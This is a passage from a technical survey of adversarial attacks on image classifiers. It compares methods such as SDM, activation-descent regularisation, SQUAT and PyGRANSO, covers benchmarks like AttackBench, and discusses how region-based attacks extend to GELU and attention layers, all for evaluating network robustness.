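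In 2026, Liu and colleagues introduced Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) to address attacks that reach a high loss but still fail. Its first stage lowers the probability of the correct class. Later stages also lower the probabilities of the second, third, fourth and fifth most probable classes in turn, so that more probability goes to the strongest competitor. The attack repeats this cycle several times. For example, a 500-step run has four cycles of five stages, with 25 steps per stage.

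For a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, SDM's success rate averaged 54.3% across four types of adversarial training, 4.2 points higher than Auto-PGD's but only 1.8 points higher than Carlini–Wagner's. On the network where PGD had missed 190 images that Carlini–Wagner broke, SDM missed 20 of them. Liu and colleagues report that SDM performs about as well as AutoAttack and that the two together are stronger. They chose the numbers of cycles, stages and steps by experiment, and warn that other networks may need different values.

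### Methods between the two families

Yu and Gao's activation-descent regularisation follows gradients but also estimates which neurons it would help to switch. It gives each neuron a state variable q between 0 and 1, similar to the yes/no variable in the mixed-integer program. A surrogate network replaces the ReLU by multiplying the neuron's pre-activation by a smooth function of q. The gradient with respect to q then indicates whether turning the neuron on or off would improve the objective.

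The input and the states can disagree, so the attack adds a penalty. If q is on the wrong side of ½, the penalty is

|z|/‖v‖ · |q − ½|

where v is the gradient of the neuron's pre-activation. The first factor is the distance to the wall at which the neuron switches, according to the current affine map. Lowering the penalty moves either the input towards the wall or the state back to its actual value. The penalty method in the previous section also separates a neuron's output from its true value, but it solves a convex program in each round, while Yu and Gao take gradient steps on the input and all the states together.

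Yu and Gao's method did about as well as PGD on an MNIST network with ordinary training. On an adversarially trained one, it succeeded on 27.93% of images, compared with 4.92% for PGD. Both attacks used the cross-entropy loss. The only other attack tested was the fast gradient sign method, so the result doesn't show how much AutoAttack's losses and step rule would have narrowed the gap.

Each step of the region-based attack took 17 times as long as a PGD step on MNIST, 13 times on CIFAR-10 and 6 times on ImageNet. The ratio is lower on ImageNet partly because Yu and Gao used state variables only for the last layer there and treated all other neurons as ordinary gradient descent does.

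SQUAT, the sequential quadratic programming attack from 2022, solves minimum-norm programs without sign constraints. The three-neuron network shows why it needs a step factor α below 1. Suppose the attack starts at (0.6, 1), an input of the target class where all three neurons are on. The linearised program's solution is (−0.125, 0.125), where the network's actual margin is 1.5. With α = 1, the attack moves to that point and then alternates between it and (0.75, 0.75) forever.

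With α = 0.3, the first step ends at about (0.38, 0.74), in the region where neuron 2 is off. The attack then converges to (0.4, 0.8), the solution of that region's program. This is the true minimum, which the region program from (0.5, 1) missed. Dropping the sign constraints can therefore help or harm, depending on the step length. Each of these first-order steps takes one forward and ten backward passes, according to Beuzeville and colleagues.

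*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang et al., 2023) uses PyGRANSO, a general solver for constrained problems involving functions with kinks. PyGRANSO also solves a series of quadratic programs, but it approximates the curvature from successive gradients. An image attack has thousands of pixel limits, which would slow the solver down, so Liang et al. combine them into a single constraint that the ℓ2 norm of all violations must be zero.

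The main advantage of region-based attacks over PGD is that they have a test for when to stop. PGD and its variants stop after a fixed number of steps, and Liang and colleagues found that AutoAttack's default limits often end the search before it reaches its best value. Their solver instead checks whether the constraints hold within a tolerance and the input is close to a stationary point. This test works across regions but can't rule out a better input elsewhere, while a region program gives a definite answer within its own region.

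The table gives robust accuracy after combining the results for the cross-entropy and margin losses.

| Dataset and budget | Auto-PGD | General solver | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 80.92% | 80.87% | 80.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 0.03 | 67.33% | 68.17% | 67.26% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2, 4.7 | 40.86% | 40.60% | 40.46% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞, 0.016 | 45.20% | 47.72% | 45.12% |

The general solver was slightly better than Auto-PGD for ℓ2 and worse for ℓ∞, and it took about ten times as long. Adding its results to Auto-PGD's lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so on these networks a very different optimiser succeeded on few inputs where Auto-PGD had failed. For minimum-norm attacks, the general solver was mostly faster than FAB.

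### Region-based attacks in recent benchmarks

Recent benchmarks don't include region-based attacks. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still described AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks. Some evaluations leave out even FAB. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits it because it was much less effective on the networks tested. But the difference was small on the network in the table of passes, where FAB alone left a robust accuracy of 68.26%, compared with 67.78% for Auto-PGD with the DLR loss.

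AttackBench compares attacks by how close they come to the smallest known perturbations. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes it as a framework for gradient-based attacks, with a fixed limit on forward and backward passes. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to combinations of attacks, drawn from seven gradient-based minimum-norm methods that include ALMA, DDN and a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD. With 12,000 passes per image, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 test networks for ℓ1, on 12 for ℓ2 and on 10 for ℓ∞.

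Each method in this pool may use at most 1,000 passes per run. The 2019 region solver could use all of them on a single region, so it would need major changes to compete under this limit. In the December 2025 study of random networks, gradient search overtook the linear-program walk on all but the smallest networks because each linear program took too long.

The benchmark also can't detect adversarial inputs that every method in its pool misses, because Scionis and colleagues score each attack against the smallest perturbation that any of the seven methods found. An attack can score almost perfectly and still miss such inputs. Zhang and colleagues' branch-and-bound attack found adversarial inputs for just under 3% of the images on which AutoAttack, PGD and a verifier had all failed, so such inputs do exist, at least on small networks. Region programs and exact solvers remain useful for checking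 whether other attacks have missed any.

### Networks without exact linear regions

The 2019 region attack supports fully connected and convolutional layers, skip connections, average and max pooling, batch normalisation, ReLU, and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. Each is affine once the on/off states and the position of each pool's maximum are fixed. Many current networks, including most transformers, contain operations outside this list.

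GELU, a common replacement for ReLU, outputs z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This function is curved, so no activation pattern makes the network affine. An attacker could treat each GELU as a ReLU, which changes its output by at most 0.17. But these errors can grow from layer to layer, and the margin computed by the program would no longer match the network's.

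A better approach is to replace each GELU with its tangent at the current pre-activation zᵏ. The second derivative of GELU is never larger than about 0.8, so the error is at most 0.4r² when z is within r of zᵏ. With r = 0.1, this is 0.004 per neuron. The limits |z − zᵏ| ≤ r replace the sign constraints, and the method becomes ordinary sequential convex programming with a trust region. The attacker has to adjust r, and the proof that the margin never rises no longer applies.

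Softmax attention, the central operation in transformers, computes weighted averages of vectors. The weights depend on exponentials of products of other vectors, and all of these vectors depend on the input. Fixing the weights at their current values would make the operation affine, but the result would generally be exact only at the current input, whereas fixing a ReLU pattern gives an affine function that is exact throughout a region. Layer normalisation, which divides by the standard deviation of a layer's values, isn't affine either. Croce and colleagues had to remove a similar operation, applied only to the input image, from their largest networks.

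Gradient-based attacks need only the network's scores and their gradients, so they work on attention-based networks without changes. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) applies AutoAttack to such models, and the 105 networks that Pan and colleagues tested include vision transformers.

SQUAT's second phase, which uses second derivatives, also makes more sense on smooth networks than on ReLU networks. But a standard-size ImageNet image has 150,528 input values, so one second-order step would take about 150,000 forward passes and as many backward passes.
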